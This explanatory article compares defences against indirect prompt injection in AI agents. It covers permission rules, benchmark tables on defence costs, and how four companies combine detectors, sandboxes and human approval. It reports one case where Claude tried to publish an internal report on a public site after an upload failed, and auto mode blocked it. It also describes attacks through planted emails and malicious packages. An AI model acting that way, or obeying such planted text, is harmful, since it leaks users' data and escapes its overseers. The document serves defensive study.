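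A more specific rule could help, such as having software compare each refund with the order record, or each price in the purchasing assistant's order sheet with the current price agreement. Someone would have to decide in advance which record to check each value against. Labels don't remove that work because, as Zhang and colleagues point out about CaMeL and FIDES, tracking where a value came from doesn't establish that its source had the authority to decide the matter.

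### Rules that people write for convenience

Permission controls also depend on the people who configure them, who often want fewer interruptions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. This narrower-looking rule permits nearly anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or open a network connection. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

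Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it runs, so the commands still go to the action check. Auto mode has to identify which rules are too broad, and Anthropic admits that any list of them will be incomplete.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guide recommends that owners who allow interpreters use a stricter setting, which requires separate approval for code written directly into a command. It also recommends hard limits, such as a sandbox, for any damage the owner "would not accept on a bad day". But the sandbox is off by default, so the people most likely to write careless rules may also be the ones without it.

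### The cost in finished work

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends combining several of ten kinds of defence, and lists complexity, slower performance and false alarms among the drawbacks. *DefenseComposer* measured how such combinations affect an agent's work. It tested 66 setups on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with 40 harmless tasks and 240 attacked runs. The table shows four of these setups. A "cleaner" is a model that removes suspicious text from tool outputs.

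| Defences | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Text markers and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Action check and one cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Text markers, action check and two cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.4% and 0.0% is one attack in 240. The last setup prevented that attack but gave up nearly all useful work. The agent never called a tool that could change anything in its 240 attacked runs, so the 0.0% mostly reflects an agent that had stopped functioning. When the researchers adapted attacks to the complete two-defence and four-defence setups, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against each.

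The defences also slowed the agent. With the action check and one cleaner, an average task took almost 16 minutes, compared with 15 seconds without defences. Few people would wait 16 minutes for a summary, though some of the delay may come from how the researchers ran the extra models.

In the four-defence setup, the researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with each other. For example, markers that one defence adds can corrupt a file's identifier, and a cleaner can remove evidence that a later check needs to approve a call. Repairing the handovers between defences raised task completion from 5% to 35%, with no successful attacks. In six other setups, an AI coding agent that followed rules drawn from such repairs raised completion from 85.4% to 100%. Part of the loss in completed tasks therefore comes from poor engineering, which a company can fix if it tests the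 whole system rather than each layer separately.

Fixed rules have reduced agents' usefulness by very different amounts. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls its task needs. On three of the four models with usable figures, Progent cut the agent's usefulness by 64 to 75%, with no clear reduction in attacks. A control modelled on CaMeL reduced usefulness less, but it didn't clearly reduce attacks either. The researchers had adapted both systems to an agent that works through a command shell, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. A single shell command can do many different things, which probably makes it hard to write a rule that is both safe and useful.

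At the other extreme, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an average loss of only 0.7 percentage points across four models. Its system, Argus, runs in the core of the operating system. It usually stops just the offending program or connection, so the agent can detect the failure and try another way. Even one model with a fairly high false-alarm rate lost little. The harm from a false alarm evidently depends on whether the agent can continue afterwards.

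Zhao, Li and colleagues also report that ClawGuard protects agents without making them less useful on three benchmarks of ordinary work. But completion rates don't measure the time users spend confirming rules and deciding unclear cases. A busy employee may also come to approve the rules as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands.

### How four companies combine their defences

All four companies expect some planted text to get past their detectors, but they put their fixed limits in different places.

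| Company and product | Judged by models | Fixed limits | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Tool outputs and proposed actions | User's permission rules; optional sandbox | After repeated blocks |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Resistance trained into the main model | Public-address check; optional Lockdown Mode | Before opening an unverified address |
| Google, Chrome | Pages, proposed actions and choice of sites | Public-address check; list of sensitive sites | Before payments, messages and some logins |
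| Microsoft, Copilot and Agent Framework | Incoming content | Blocked display leaks; file and data labels | Before sending a draft, or when a label rule objects |

Anthropic relies most heavily on models. Organisations can add to the list of actions that its check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. The wording of these rules is fixed, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under them. The check also takes account of whether a destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff that involved no attacker. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

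Anthropic regards sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and network access breaks the isolation. By default, its check trusts only the repository the user is working in, so a company has to list any other internal services it wants the check to trust. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI goes furthest in restricting its product, but only for users who opt in. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it switches off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. An employee using it could upload the supplier's email and get a summary, but couldn't have ChatGPT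 look up a competitor's current price.

OpenAI warns that even with these restrictions, data may leak through apps the administrator has enabled, and a planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Personal users can also turn it off for a single chat, and they are likely to do so when a task needs the live web.

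Many tasks need access to the open web. If the employee wants prices from suppliers the company has never used, a destination list would block the sites the assistant has to visit. Google's design for Chrome is meant to keep the web open while limiting which sites the agent can use for each task. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a component with no exposure to web content decides which sites are relevant. The agent may read some of them and may click or type on others. Data from the readable sites can go only to the sites where the agent may act. Another fixed check, much like OpenAI's, restricts any web address the model writes to known public ones.

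In a price comparison, the site limits would prevent a hijacked agent from carrying the rival's quotation to an unrelated site. The agent could still type it into a form on a supplier's site that it had permission to use. Google has two further defences for that case. A separate model, much like Anthropic's check, receives a description of the proposed action but not the page's text, and the agent should ask the user before it sends a message. Parker says the first version of the site limits was simpler than the full design and would need tuning to avoid unnecessary interruptions.

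An open network also exposes programmers to malicious packages. Willison describes a project whose instructions tell the agent to download and run a package before testing. The package steals data, but the command would look like routine setup, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A sandbox without private data or open network access could limit the damage, but the agent couldn't use either when a task needed it.

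Microsoft relies more on labels. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. When a tool call breaks a label rule, the software refuses it or asks a person to decide. As in the original design, one untrusted text can block legitimate work later in the run. A missing label can instead allow actions the rules should block, because the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the mail tool, the supplier's email counts as trusted, and the rule against acting on untrusted text does not apply.
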